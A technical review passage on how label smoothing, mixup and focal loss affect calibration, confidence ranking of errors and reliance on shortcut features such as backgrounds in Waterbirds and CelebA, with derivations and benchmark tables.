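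In one street scene, a network trained with ordinary labels and one trained with label smoothing both labelled part of a sidewalk as road. These pixels ranked among the uncertain ones for the first network but among the most confident for the second, so a car that relied on the second network's ranking to decide when to ask for help would have had no warning.

Label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that papers sometimes don't mention it. Xia and colleagues found it in the training recipes of several public networks that other researchers had found to be accurate but poor at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones. Those networks differ in many other ways, so this finding supports the controlled experiments but can't show on its own that label smoothing caused the poor ranking.

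Some smaller experiments used two-class tasks, which are closer to Waterbirds and CelebA. In such tasks, neither a temperature nor the ideal output of label smoothing can change how answers are ranked by confidence. The researchers trained small networks on bank-marketing data, online-shopping data and film reviews, with a = 0.6, which changes the labels to 70% and 30%. In all three cases, label smoothing raised the error rate averaged over coverage, while accuracy was very similar on the bank and shopping data and slightly better on the reviews. The evidence from the bank and shopping data is weak, since the effect was smaller and the networks made too few errors for precise curves. Uniform shrinkage cannot explain any of these results.

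### Why right answers lose the most confidence

Xia and colleagues explain the change in ranking through the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each logit. For cross-entropy, the gradient for the logit of class k is the network's probability minus the target probability. Averaged over the labels an image could carry, it is

p_k − π_k with ordinary labels, and

p_k − [(1 − a) · π_k + a/K] with label smoothing.

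Subtracting the expression for ordinary labels from the one for label smoothing gives what label smoothing adds:

a · π_k − a/K.

For the class the network predicts, π_k is the chance that the prediction is right, or 1 − P_error. The extra gradient on the largest logit is therefore

a(1 − P_error) − a/K.

Training moves a logit opposite to its gradient, so a positive gradient pushes the largest logit down. The push depends on how likely the prediction is to be wrong, not on the network's confidence.

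Suppose a two-class network makes two predictions with 90% confidence, and a = 0.1. The first is for an ordinary landbird on land, and its chance of error is 10%, as the confidence implies. The extra gradient is 0.1 · 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.04, which lowers confidence compared with standard training. The second is for an unusual image on which the network is wrong 60% of the time. Its extra gradient is 0.1 · 0.4 − 0.05 = −0.01, which slightly raises confidence. Label smoothing therefore ranks the likely error above the likely right answer in confidence.

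The imbalance arises only when images with the same confidence have different error rates, a difference that grouping loss measures. If the network fitted both kinds of image equally well, all predictions with 90% confidence would have the same chance of error and get the same push.

The effect of label smoothing also depends on the size of the standard gradient. If a two-class network is right about an unambiguous training image with 99.3% confidence, the standard gradient is 0.993 − 1 = −0.007, which raises confidence slightly. Label smoothing adds 0.05, which makes the gradient positive, so confidence falls instead. If the network is wrong with 95.3% confidence, the standard gradient is 0.953, which strongly corrects the error, and label smoothing reduces it to 0.903. Label smoothing therefore reverses the direction of training for very confident right answers but only slightly weakens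 the correction of errors.

This argument is about training images, so Xia and colleagues checked whether the imbalance carries over to held-out images by comparing right and wrong answers that had the same confidence. The largest logit was usually higher for the wrong answers in smoothed networks, but about the same for both in networks trained on ordinary labels. This difference is why rescaling the logits after training can repair much of the ranking in smoothed networks but improves it little in the others.

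### Photographs mixed with sketches

If poorly fitted images lose less confidence than well-fitted ones, adding images that the network fits badly should make the problem worse. Xia and colleagues tested this by mixing 40,000 ImageNet photographs with the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, which are drawings of the same 1,000 classes. The networks had trained only on photographs. The table shows what the ResNet-50 accepted when it answered for the most confident 10% of the combined set:

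| Training labels | Photographs accepted | Wrong | Sketches accepted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,940 | 94 (1.2%) | 1,148 | 74 (6.4%) |
| Smoothed, a = 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 (2.3%) | 1,666 | 296 (17.8%) |
| Smoothed, a = 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 (3.3%) | 2,280 | 549 (24.1%) |
| Smoothed, a = 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 (3.8%) | 2,362 | 647 (27.4%) |

At a = 0.1, the number of accepted errors nearly doubled among photographs and quadrupled among sketches. The classifier accepted 598 fewer correctly classified photographs than before, but 296 more correctly classified sketches and 302 more errors, 222 of them on sketches. We would expect this pattern from the gradient argument. The network fits photographs well, so right answers on photographs lose the most confidence, and other predictions move past them in the ranking.

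Label smoothing improved accuracy on the combined set, which may explain some of the additional correct sketches. The improvement makes the extra accepted errors more striking, because the classifier accepted more errors even though it made fewer overall.

The vision transformer showed a milder version of the same trend. The error rate among accepted sketches rose from 6.3% with ordinary labels to 11.9% at a = 0.1 and 20.0% at a = 0.3.

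### From sketches to waterbirds on land

The sketches resemble a minority group in that the network does worse on them than on other images, and the same threshold has to apply to both. For the sketches, label smoothing clearly made confident errors more common among accepted predictions. Waterbirds on land differ from the sketches in ways that could weaken this effect.

A sketch is unfamiliar because of its style, and it may not contain anything that consistently points to one wrong class. In a picture of a waterbird on land, the bird and the background may both be familiar, and the error comes from the mismatch between them.

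The imbalance also depends on memorization. Xia and colleagues derive the extra gradient on the largest logit for single training labels, without averaging over the labels an image could carry. It is a − a/K if the network classifies the training image correctly and −a/K if it does not, or 0.05 and −0.05 for two classes and a = 0.1. If a smoothed network memorized all 56 training waterbirds on land, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did with ordinary labels, it would get the full extra gradient of 0.05 on each of them, the same as on a landbird on land. The imbalance would then exist only before the network had memorized these exceptions. It would last longer in networks that never memorize them, perhaps because training stops early or includes a strong penalty on large weights.

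However, memorization may not protect the ranking. Zhu and colleagues (2024) note that deep networks often classify nearly all their training images correctly, yet label smoothing still did severe damage on CIFAR-10. The imbalance early in training may have a lasting effect, or the harm may come from giving easy and hard images the same target, which would also affect a network that memorizes.

There is also reason to expect shortcut errors on Waterbirds to lose confidence. The network mislabels a new waterbird on land because of its background, and it learns to associate land with landbirds mainly from the 3,498 landbirds on land. Once it classifies these correctly, label smoothing pushes their logits down. Even if the network got all 56 waterbirds on land wrong, their opposite push would be small by comparison. Overall, the network should respond less strongly to land backgrounds, which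 would lower its confidence on the shortcut errors too.

The ranking depends on how much the network's response to the birds shrinks relative to its response to the background. If both shrink by the same proportion, the errors keep their place in the ranking. If the response to the birds shrinks by a larger proportion, the errors move up, and if it shrinks by a smaller one, they move down. We can't tell which will happen from the gradient on the logits, because it does not determine which features the network changes to reach its new target.

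None of the experiments described here used Waterbirds or CelebA. A direct test would train the same network with several values of a and compare how minority-group errors rank against right answers, both within their group and across the whole test set. It would also have to separate changes in ranking from changes in worst-group accuracy. Without such a test, the sketch result is a reason for concern about minority groups, but it cannot show the size or even the direction of the effect.

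### Fine-tuned language models

Recent work has applied label smoothing to language models, which often become more overconfident during instruction tuning, when they are trained on example instructions and good answers. Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned several open models with a = 0.1 and tested them on multiple-choice questions. After tuning on one collection of instructions, the ECE of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 5.0% to 1.2%, while its accuracy went from 65.1% to 64.6%. The ECE of Mistral 7B fell from 9.6% to 2.8%, and its accuracy went from 60.0% to 60.3%.

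The benefit was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and smaller still for the 1-billion-parameter version. Lu and colleagues explain this mathematically. These models choose the next word or word fragment from a very large vocabulary but have relatively small internal representations. That limits how much probability they can concentrate on one option, so they have less overconfidence for label smoothing to remove.

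This study mainly reports calibration and accuracy, so it doesn't settle how errors are ranked. The gradient argument still applies to a language model. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, as in Google's Gemma 2, a/K is practically zero, so the extra gradient on the largest logit is close to a(1 − P_error). This gradient is near 0.1 for a prediction that is almost certainly right and near zero for one that is almost certainly wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether this changes the ranking of complete answers.

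*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models more overconfident in every language tested, including those unlikely to appear in the tuning data, and proposes label smoothing as a remedy. Rare languages, like minority groups, are scarce in the data, but they do not involve a shortcut that points to the wrong answer.

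Better calibration for a rare class also does not guarantee better ranking. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined models that detect several clinical conditions at once. Giving rare conditions more weight in the loss improved calibration for individual classes but did not consistently make abstention more reliable. This method differs from label smoothing, but it produced the same gap between calibration and reliable abstention.

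Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, studied which training examples cause overconfidence. They sorted questions by whether a language model could already answer them. When they tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it could already answer, accuracy on new questions levelled off after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising. By the end, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better when the model was tuned on unfamiliar questions, with an AUROC of 85% instead of 77% after 600 steps.

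They therefore applied the penalty only to examples the model already seemed to know:

loss = cross-entropy + I · α · penalty.

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, which can be label smoothing or a related method. The indicator I is 1 if the cross-entropy on the example is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers update the threshold during training so that it best separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Across the tasks, the approach cut the ECE of Llama 3 8B by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning.

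Ordinary label smoothing weakens the gradient's correction on examples the model gets wrong, and this rule restores it in full. The imbalance remains, because the examples the model already fits still get the full downward push and the others get none. On Waterbirds, the images with low loss early in training would probably be mostly those whose background matches the bird. The rule would then smooth the majority groups first and leave the waterbirds on land with ordinary labels until the network had memorized them.

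## Label smoothing and mixup when a shortcut predicts every training label

Label smoothing may weaken a network's response to the bird, to the background or to both, and the gradient on the logits does not determine which. A mathematical result for simple models shows that, for both label smoothing and mixup, the answer depends on which feature varies less within a class.

### Mixup and average calibration

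Mixup draws two training images at random, x_i and x_j, and blends them pixel by pixel:

mixed image = λ · x_i + (1 − λ) · x_j.

It mixes their labels, y_i and y_j, in the same proportions, so the loss is

loss = −[λ · ln p(y_i) + (1 − λ) · ln p(y_j)],

where p(y) is the probability the network gives to label y for the mixed image.

Suppose the first image shows a waterbird on water, the second shows a landbird on land, and λ = 0.7. The blend looks like the first image with a faint copy of the second laid over it, and its label is 70% waterbird and 30% landbird. The loss is 0.61 if the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 70%, and rises to 0.93 at 95% and 1.39 at 99%. If both images have the same label, the blend keeps that label in full.

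Mixup draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With a small α, λ is usually close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates the blend. With α = 1, all values of λ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and with a large α, most blends are close to half and half.

Early evidence suggested that mixup improves average calibration. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) tested it on text and several image datasets, including ImageNet, and found that it usually brought confidence closer to accuracy. For a ResNet-18, mixup lowered the ECE from 2.3% to 1.9% on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.4, and from 4.9% to 3.5% on CIFAR-100 with α = 0.5. Accuracy rose by about one point in both cases. At α = 1, however, the networks became underconfident, with an ECE of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 9.1% on CIFAR-100.

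The improvement depended on mixing the labels. When the researchers blended the images but gave each blend the full label of the image that contributed more, calibration did not improve in the same way.

Later results were less favourable. Luo, Tao and colleagues cite three studies in *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) in which plain mixup did not improve calibration. They suggest that what a network learns from unrealistic blended images carries over poorly to real photographs. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, mixup also made confidence less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

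Mixup can also help a network give familiar inputs higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of photographs and tested it on photographs of other classes. The network gave a familiar photograph higher confidence than an unfamiliar one 83% of the time with mixup, 81% with standard training and 56% with temperature scaling. With random noise in place of the unfamiliar photographs, the figures were 96%, 73% and 54%. As with the ImageNet sketches, the result may not apply to shortcut errors, where the misleading feature is familiar.

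### Why a constant feature gives the lowest loss

In *For Better or For Worse?*, Chidambaram and Ge (2025) analyze binary linear classifiers whose inputs contain two features. One feature varies little within a class, while the other varies a lot but separates the classes by a wider margin.

In one of their examples, each feature is a single number. The varied feature lies anywhere between 1 and 10 in the positive class and between −1 and −10 in the negative class. The steady feature is always 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class. We can think of the first as an object that may be faint or clear, and of the second as a dim background that is the same throughout a class. Either one is enough to classify every training image. The logit is

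z = w_o · object + w_b · background,

where w_o and w_b are the weights that the classifier learns.

With label smoothing at a = 0.1, the loss on a positive image is lowest at a logit of 2.94, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Two classifiers that each use one feature would give these confidences:

| | Faint object (1) | Average object (5.5) | Clear object (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only, w_o = 0.54 | 63% | 95% | 99.5% |
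| Background only, w_b = 29.4 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the background can give every image 95% confidence, which achieves the lowest possible loss, 0.20. No weight does this for a classifier that uses only the object, so its average loss cannot fall below about 0.25. Adding any weight on the object to the background classifier would move some images away from 95%, so the best classifier ignores the object.

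The proof relies on the curvature of the loss. If two images have logits of 0.94 and 4.94, the average logit is ideal but the average loss is 0.32, compared with 0.20 if both had logits of 2.94. In general, as long as the logits stay within a bounded range,

average loss ≥ loss at the average logit + c · variance of the logits,

where c is a positive constant.

The same reasoning applies to mixup. If we blend a positive and a negative image with λ = 0.7, the target is 70% positive, a logit of 0.85, no matter which two images we chose. The background of the blend is the same for every pair, at 0.7 · 0.1 − 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.04. But the object ranges from 0.7 · 1 − 0.3 · 10 = −2.3 to 0.7 · 10 − 0.3 · 1 = 6.7, so it sometimes indicates the wrong class. No linear classifier can match the target for every λ, but if the background is constant, the one that fits best overall still gives the object no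 weight.

Chidambaram and Ge prove that, under both label smoothing and mixup, the weight on the varied feature is at most proportional to the variance of the steady one. The weight on the object therefore shrinks to zero as the background becomes constant. This holds for any amount of label smoothing, and for any symmetric distribution of mixup's λ as long as some mixing occurs.

The theorem does not depend on which feature is the shortcut. If the training photographs showed stop signs in many places, the sign would be the steady feature, and we would want a classifier that learned only the sign.

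They also prove a weaker result for any classifier, including deep networks. The loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times the variance of the output probabilities within each class. In a linear classifier, any variation in the object carries over to the logit, but a deep network can learn to give the same output for a faint bird and a clear one, so it may still use varied objects.

### Why weight decay favours the object

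With ordinary labels there is no ideal logit, because the loss keeps falling as the logit for the right class grows. Variation between images matters little once all the logits are large. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then makes a difference to which feature the classifier uses:

loss = cross-entropy + (β/2) · (w_o² + w_b²),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With an object weight of 2.94, every positive image in the example has a logit of at least 2.94. To get the same logit from the background, the classifier would need a weight of 29.4, and the penalty would be 100 times as large.

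Chidambaram and Ge prove that the varied feature receives at least half of the total squared weight if it always separates the classes by more than the steady feature does. The proof shows that any other split could be improved. Suppose w_o = 3 and w_b = 4. An image with a faint object has a logit of 3 · 1 + 4 · 0.1 = 3.4. Changing both weights to 3.54 leaves the penalty the same but raises this logit to 3.9 and also raises the logits of all other positive images, so the original weights did not minimize the loss.

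The theorems on label smoothing and mixup assume no weight decay, although training recipes often include it alongside these methods. In the example, adding weight decay to label smoothing reverses the result. At β = 0.0005, the lowest total loss is about 0.32 for a classifier that uses only the background and 0.25 for one that uses only the object. So the theory explains why label smoothing might favor a constant shortcut, but even modest weight decay can outweigh this effect if the shortcut is faint.

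### One altered number in each photograph

Chidambaram and Ge tested the theory on photographs with logistic regression, a linear classifier. They used two classes from CIFAR-10 and, separately, two from CIFAR-100, and rescaled the pixel values to have mean 0 and variance 1. In every training photograph, they then replaced one color value of one pixel with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They did not change the test photographs, so a classifier that used only this value would label every training photograph correctly but be of little use on the test set.

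They tried 20 evenly spaced settings of each method and averaged five runs per setting:

| Method | Range of settings | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | β from 0 to 0.1 | Much lower at every setting above 0 |
| Label smoothing | a from 0 to 0.75 | High at every setting |
| Mixup | α from 0 to 8 | High at every setting |

The learned weights explain the errors. Label smoothing and mixup produced a much larger weight on the altered number, relative to the weights on the rest of the photograph, than weight decay did.

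However, each range starts at 0, which is standard training without weight decay, and test error was high there too. The experiment therefore shows that label smoothing and mixup did not remove a reliance on the shortcut that was already present without them, but it does not show that they caused it.

The failure of standard training departs from the theory, which predicts that standard training will eventually favour the varied feature even without weight decay. Chidambaram and Ge attribute the difference to their optimizer, Adam, and to training that probably ended too early.

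They also added a weight decay of 0.0005 to the classifiers trained with label smoothing and mixup, which made no difference. But the smallest non-zero value in their weight-decay experiment was about 0.005, ten times as strong, so it is unclear whether the amounts that worked with ordinary labels would also have worked with label smoothing or mixup.

### Digits on colored backgrounds

Chidambaram and Ge ran a ten-class test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own background color in the training set, then reassigned the colors among the digits in the test set. For example, dark red might be the background for every 3 in training and every 7 in testing. The model was a small neural network with two layers and 2,048 hidden units.

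The settings and pattern of results were the same as in the first experiment. Test error was high at every setting of label smoothing and mixup, and much lower at every non-zero weight decay. This extends the finding to a nonlinear model and to a shortcut that covers many pixels. These pixels also varied within a class, because the digit covered different parts of the background in each image.

The colors were very dim, with no value above 16 on a scale that runs to 255. Chidambaram and Ge explain that weight decay succeeds only if the colors are this dim, because dimness makes the digit the stronger feature. Label smoothing and mixup would fail without it too. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are ordinary photographs and aren't dim, so weight decay may not help there. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, a much stronger weight penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

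### Confidence on the resulting errors

Both experiments measured error, not confidence, but we can calculate what label smoothing would do to a classifier that relied entirely on the shortcut.

For the colored digits with a = 0.1, the target for the true class is 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 91%. The test images use the same colors as the training images, so a network that used only color would give about 91% confidence to every test image, and most of its answers would be wrong. With ordinary labels, its confidence in the same errors would approach 100%. Label smoothing would therefore lower confidence in the shortcut errors, but it would not help identify them, because right and wrong answers would have the same confidence.

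Training on the altered photographs could produce a much worse result. The classifier needs a weight of 29.4 to turn a value of 0.1 into a logit of 2.94, which corresponds to 95% confidence. In the unaltered test photographs, the same position holds ordinary pixel values, typically around 1 in size after rescaling. The logit would then be around 29 in size, and confidence would be almost 100% on right and wrong answers alike. A penalty can therefore limit confidence on training images without limiting it on images where the shortcut feature takes larger values.

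### A few exceptions in the training data

In both experiments, the shortcut matched the label in every training image, so there were no minority groups. The images and labels gave no evidence that the digit, rather than the color, was the intended feature. Waterbirds and CelebA do contain exceptions, and even a few can weaken the argument from variance.

Suppose the background in the linear example pointed to the wrong class in 5% of images, as it does in Waterbirds. Within the positive class, it would be 0.1 in 95% of images and −0.1 in the rest, which gives a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.044, or 48% of the mean. The object has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2.6, or 47% of the mean. The percentages are the right comparison because the classifier can rescale either feature through its weight. The background is no longer the steadier feature, so there is no clear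 reason for label smoothing to favour it.

These numbers depend on how much the network's response to birds varies. If it varied much more than in the example, the background could remain the steadier feature despite the exceptions. Real backgrounds, including those in Waterbirds, also vary.

### Larger networks on ordinary photographs

Chidambaram and Ge also trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adding a shortcut. All of them used a weight decay of 0.0005. Besides test error, the researchers measured how much the activations in the layer before the output varied within each class:

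| Network and data | Error: standard | Label smoothing | Mixup | Variance: standard | Label smoothing | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 8.0% | 5.9% | 198 | 33 | 18 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 551 | 6 | 95 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 491 | 2,280 | 1,701 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 31.6% | 28.6% | 26.8% | 673 | 55 | 82 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 29.4% | 28.6% | 24.9% | 310 | 13 | 23 |
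| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 28.7% | 27.7% | 23.6% | 283 | 12 | 115 |

Mixup lowered the error in all six cases, and label smoothing lowered it or left it about the same. Variance fell in every case except the ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, where it differed greatly from run to run.

On ordinary photographs, learning steadier features seems compatible with good accuracy and may contribute to it. The variance figures are hard to interpret, though, because halving every activation would cut the variance to a quarter without changing which features the network uses. These experiments also had no labelled shortcut, so they do not show whether the larger networks relied more on backgrounds.

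### Common and rare features

Other theoretical work suggests that mixup should help with unusual examples. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, consider classes that have a common feature and a rare one, as when most cows are brown and a few are black. In their model, an image consists of several patches. One contains the common or rare feature of the image's class, some contain faint traces of either class's common feature, and the rest are random noise.

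A two-layer network with standard training provably learns the common features quickly but hardly learns the rare ones. It fits the rare training images by memorizing their noise, which doesn't help it classify new images. It misclassifies nearly half of the new images with a rare feature because it responds to faint traces of the common features in them.

With mixup, some blends contain the common and the rare feature of the same class in one patch. The updates that teach the network to respond to the common feature therefore also strengthen its response to the rare one. Zou and colleagues prove that at some point in mixup training, the error on new images is close to zero. In a simulation with 300 examples, 10% of them rare, mixup produced a much stronger response to the rare feature than standard training did. The benefit came early in training and remained when they switched mixup off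 partway through.

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, reach a similar conclusion for classes with two features that appear together in varying proportions. An image might contain 10% of the first feature and 90% of the second, or the reverse. If a classifier gives only the first feature a weight of 5, its logit ranges from 0.5 to 4.5. If it gives both features a weight of 5, the logit is always 5. Keeping the logit's variance low therefore requires learning both features. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network learns both if mixup always blends pairs of training examples equally, while standard training can leave it with only one feature for almost every class. On image datasets to which they added spurious features, this form of mixup had higher accuracy than standard training.

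Chidambaram and Ge argue that their result doesn't contradict the two earlier papers, because the data differ. In the cow example, the common and rare features are both constant, and only the noise around them varies. When two features appear in varying proportions, learning both makes the output constant. In Chidambaram and Ge's model, the object varies and the background does not, so a constant output requires ignoring the object. The comparisons differ too, since both earlier papers compare mixup with standard training without weight decay.

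This answer is mathematically convincing, but it doesn't establish which model best describes a waterbird on land. Such an image is rare, and a standard network may memorize it, as in the theory of rare features. But it also contains a strong feature of the wrong class, whereas the rare cows contain only faint traces of one. Only about 2.3% of random pairs from Waterbirds include one of the 56 waterbirds on land, which is one reason to choose pairs by group instead. The effect of mixup will depend largely on whether the network's response to birds varies more or less than its response to backgrounds, and none of these experiments measured that.

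## Focal loss and mixup on the group-shift benchmarks

In theory, mixup can make a network rely more or less on a shortcut, depending on which features vary within a class. Yang and colleagues tested mixup and focal loss on real datasets with labelled groups, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and reported worst-group accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

### How focal loss weights training images

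Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy on each training image by a factor that shrinks as the fit improves:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ · ln p,

where p is the probability of the true label and γ sets the strength. At γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 2 the factor is 0.81 if the true label has a probability of 10%, but only 0.01 if it has a probability of 90%. Researchers first used focal loss to detect objects in images, where easy examples would otherwise dominate training.

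The factor changes with p, so it does not give the size of the training updates directly. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) derives them. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · ln p.

For γ = 2 this gives:

| Probability of the true label | Factor on the loss | Factor on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.19 |
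| 10% | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

Under focal loss, the updates nearly vanish once the network fits an image well, which keeps probabilities from climbing quickly toward 100%. But the gradient factor is never negative, so focal loss only slows the logit's rise, whereas label smoothing pushes the logit back down when the network fits a training image too confidently.

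Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds looks only at the background and gives 95% confidence to the label that usually goes with it. It then gives the true label a probability of 95% on the 4,555 majority-group images and 5% on the 240 minority-group images. With cross-entropy, the two sets push the logits in opposite directions with about equal total gradients, because 4,555 × 0.05 and 240 × 0.95 are both about 228. With focal loss at γ = 2, the majority's total falls to 1.7 and the minority's rises to 271. Training would therefore weaken the response to the background until confidence fell to 75%, where the gradients balance again.

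Focal loss has two partly opposing effects on this network. It discourages extreme probabilities, which weakens the response to both the bird and the background. It also gives more weight to badly fitted images, which weakens the response to the background but strengthens the response to the bird, because only the bird predicts the labels of those images. But a network can also respond to the extra weight by memorizing the 240 exceptions. They then lose that weight, and the network may still misclassify new waterbirds on land.

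### Why focal loss understates probabilities

Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, which means that its average is lowest only when a network outputs the true probabilities. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2021) proves that focal loss is not. Take a two-class image whose likelier label has a true probability π, and let q be the network's probability for that label. The average loss is

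−π · (1 − q)^γ · ln q − (1 − π) · q^γ · ln(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

π · g(q) / q = (1 − π) · g(1 − q) / (1 − q),

where g is the gradient factor from above. With cross-entropy, g is always 1, and the solution is q = π. With focal loss, the less likely label has the larger gradient factor, so the occasions when it turns out to be correct count for more than their share. This pulls q toward 50%. For γ = 2, the best outputs are:

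| True probability | 50% | 75% | 91% | 95% | 98% | 99.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best output | 50% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 90% |

The paper proves that in two-class tasks the best output understates the likelier label's probability, except at exactly 50% or 100%. With more classes, it understates the top probability whenever the output is above 50%, but can overstate it when the output is very low. The predicted label never changes. The paper also gives a formula for converting the outputs back into true probabilities after training.

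With two classes, that conversion never changes which of two images has the higher confidence. A network that fitted its data perfectly would therefore lower its confidence without changing the ranking, as it would with label smoothing. In the three invented bird pictures, confidence would fall to 86% for the bird on water, 75% for the same bird misclassified on land and 68% for the clearer bird on land, so the error would still rank between the two right answers. Focal loss can change the ranking only because real networks fit imperfectly, for example when they memorize some images or when training stops early.

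### Two errors that can cancel

Ordinary networks are usually overconfident, and focal loss understates probabilities, so the two errors can offset each other. In the 2020 paper, focal loss with γ = 3 cut a ResNet-50's calibration error from 17.5% to 5.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.3% to 2.0% on CIFAR-10. These figures use a version of the ECE with the same number of predictions in each bin.

On the paper's only two-class task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the error rose from 7.3% to 16.0%. The best temperature afterwards was 0.5, which doubles every logit, so the network had become badly underconfident.

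Adding another penalty can also make a model underconfident. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning*, trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. The ECE was 3.6% with standard training, 2.9% with mixup and 1.2% with focal loss, but 27.9% with mixup and focal loss together. Accuracy was about 93% in all four cases. Temperature scaling reduced the combination's ECE to 1.7%, so most of the miscalibration was general underconfidence.

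The right amount of correction can differ even within one network. *AdaFocal* (2022) compared several values of γ for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Overall, γ = 4 gave the lowest calibration error, but the best γ differed at low, middle and high confidence.

A penalty's effect on calibration can also differ between groups. In the earlier bin of predictions with 95% confidence, accuracy was 97% for the majority group and 40% for the minority group. If a penalty lowered every confidence to 80%, the minority group's overconfidence would fall from 55 points to 40. But the majority group would become underconfident by 17 points, and the bin as a whole by 15. Pooled calibration would get much worse even though the model would be less confident in its minority-group errors.

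The 2020 paper includes a small experiment that measured confidence on errors directly. It used logistic regression with two input features and 4,000 training points, and flipped 10% of the labels. With cross-entropy, the classifier made almost all its test errors with more than 90% confidence. With focal loss (γ = 1), confidence on the errors was much lower. However, both classifiers had the same decision boundary, and the one trained with focal loss had smaller weights. Scaling down the weights of this model without changing their direction divides every logit by the same number, so focal loss lowered confidence on errors in the same way that temperature scaling would.

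### Twelve datasets and two selection rules

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets. They included focal loss as a remedy for imbalanced data and mixup as a form of data augmentation, so calibration was not the reason for testing either. Most image models started from a pretrained ResNet-50, and the models for CivilComments and MultiNLI started from BERT, a pretrained language model.

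The hyperparameter search covered 16 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and the best combination was then trained three more times with different random seeds. The values of γ for focal loss ranged from 0.5 to 5. The values of α for mixup were drawn from 1 to 10,000, a range that excludes the default of 0.2. At α = 100, about 95% of blends take between 43% and 57% from each image, so most are close to half and half.

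Someone aiming for good calibration would not choose mixing this strong, since α = 1 already made Thulasidasan and colleagues' networks underconfident. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also reports that stronger mixing can raise calibration error substantially.

The table below comes from the setting in which group labels were available throughout. Yang and colleagues chose models in this setting by worst-group accuracy on the test set, which shows the best each method could do but is not possible in practice. The ranges are standard deviations over the three runs.

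| Dataset and method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 84.1% | 69.1 ± 4.7% | 12.9 ± 1.7% |
| Waterbirds, focal loss | 89.3% | 71.6 ± 0.8% | 6.9 ± 0.1% |
| Waterbirds, mixup | 89.5% | 78.2 ± 0.4% | 7.0 ± 0.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 95.1% | 62.6 ± 1.5% | 3.3 ± 0.5% |
| CelebA, focal loss | 94.9% | 59.1 ± 2.0% | 3.2 ± 0.4% |
| CelebA, mixup | 95.4% | 57.8 ± 0.8% | 2.5 ± 0.2% |
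| CivilComments, standard | 85.4% | 63.7 ± 1.1% | 8.1 ± 0.2% |
| CivilComments, focal loss | 85.5% | 62.0 ± 1.0% | 6.7 ± 0.4% |
| CivilComments, mixup | 84.9% | 66.1 ± 1.3% | 8.4 ± 1.0% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 80.9% | 66.8 ± 0.5% | 8.1 ± 0.3% |
| MultiNLI, focal loss | 80.7% | 69.4 ± 0.7% | 4.4 ± 1.0% |
| MultiNLI, mixup | 81.4% | 68.5 ± 0.6% | 9.4 ± 0.9% |

Focal loss lowered the ECE on Waterbirds, CivilComments and MultiNLI and left it about the same on CelebA. Mixup lowered it on the two image datasets but not on the two text datasets. Neither method consistently helped the worst group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.8 points with both methods.

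Some of these differences depend on how the researchers chose the models. In another comparison, they ignored group labels and chose models by their accuracy on the worst class of the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was then 57.6% with standard training, 56.9% with focal loss and 57.8% with mixup, so the apparent harm disappeared. On MultiNLI, where focal loss had previously done better than standard training, it now did worse, with 62.4% against 66.4%.

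Mixup still improved the result on Waterbirds, from 69.1% to 77.5%. It seems not to have made this network ignore the birds, which it can do in Chidambaram and Ge's model when the background varies little.

Yang and colleagues compared 14 rules for deciding when to stop training without group labels. Stopping at the lowest validation expected calibration error (ECE) did worst, with worst-group accuracy 17.9 points below the best achievable on average. When training stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy, the gap was only 2.4 points.

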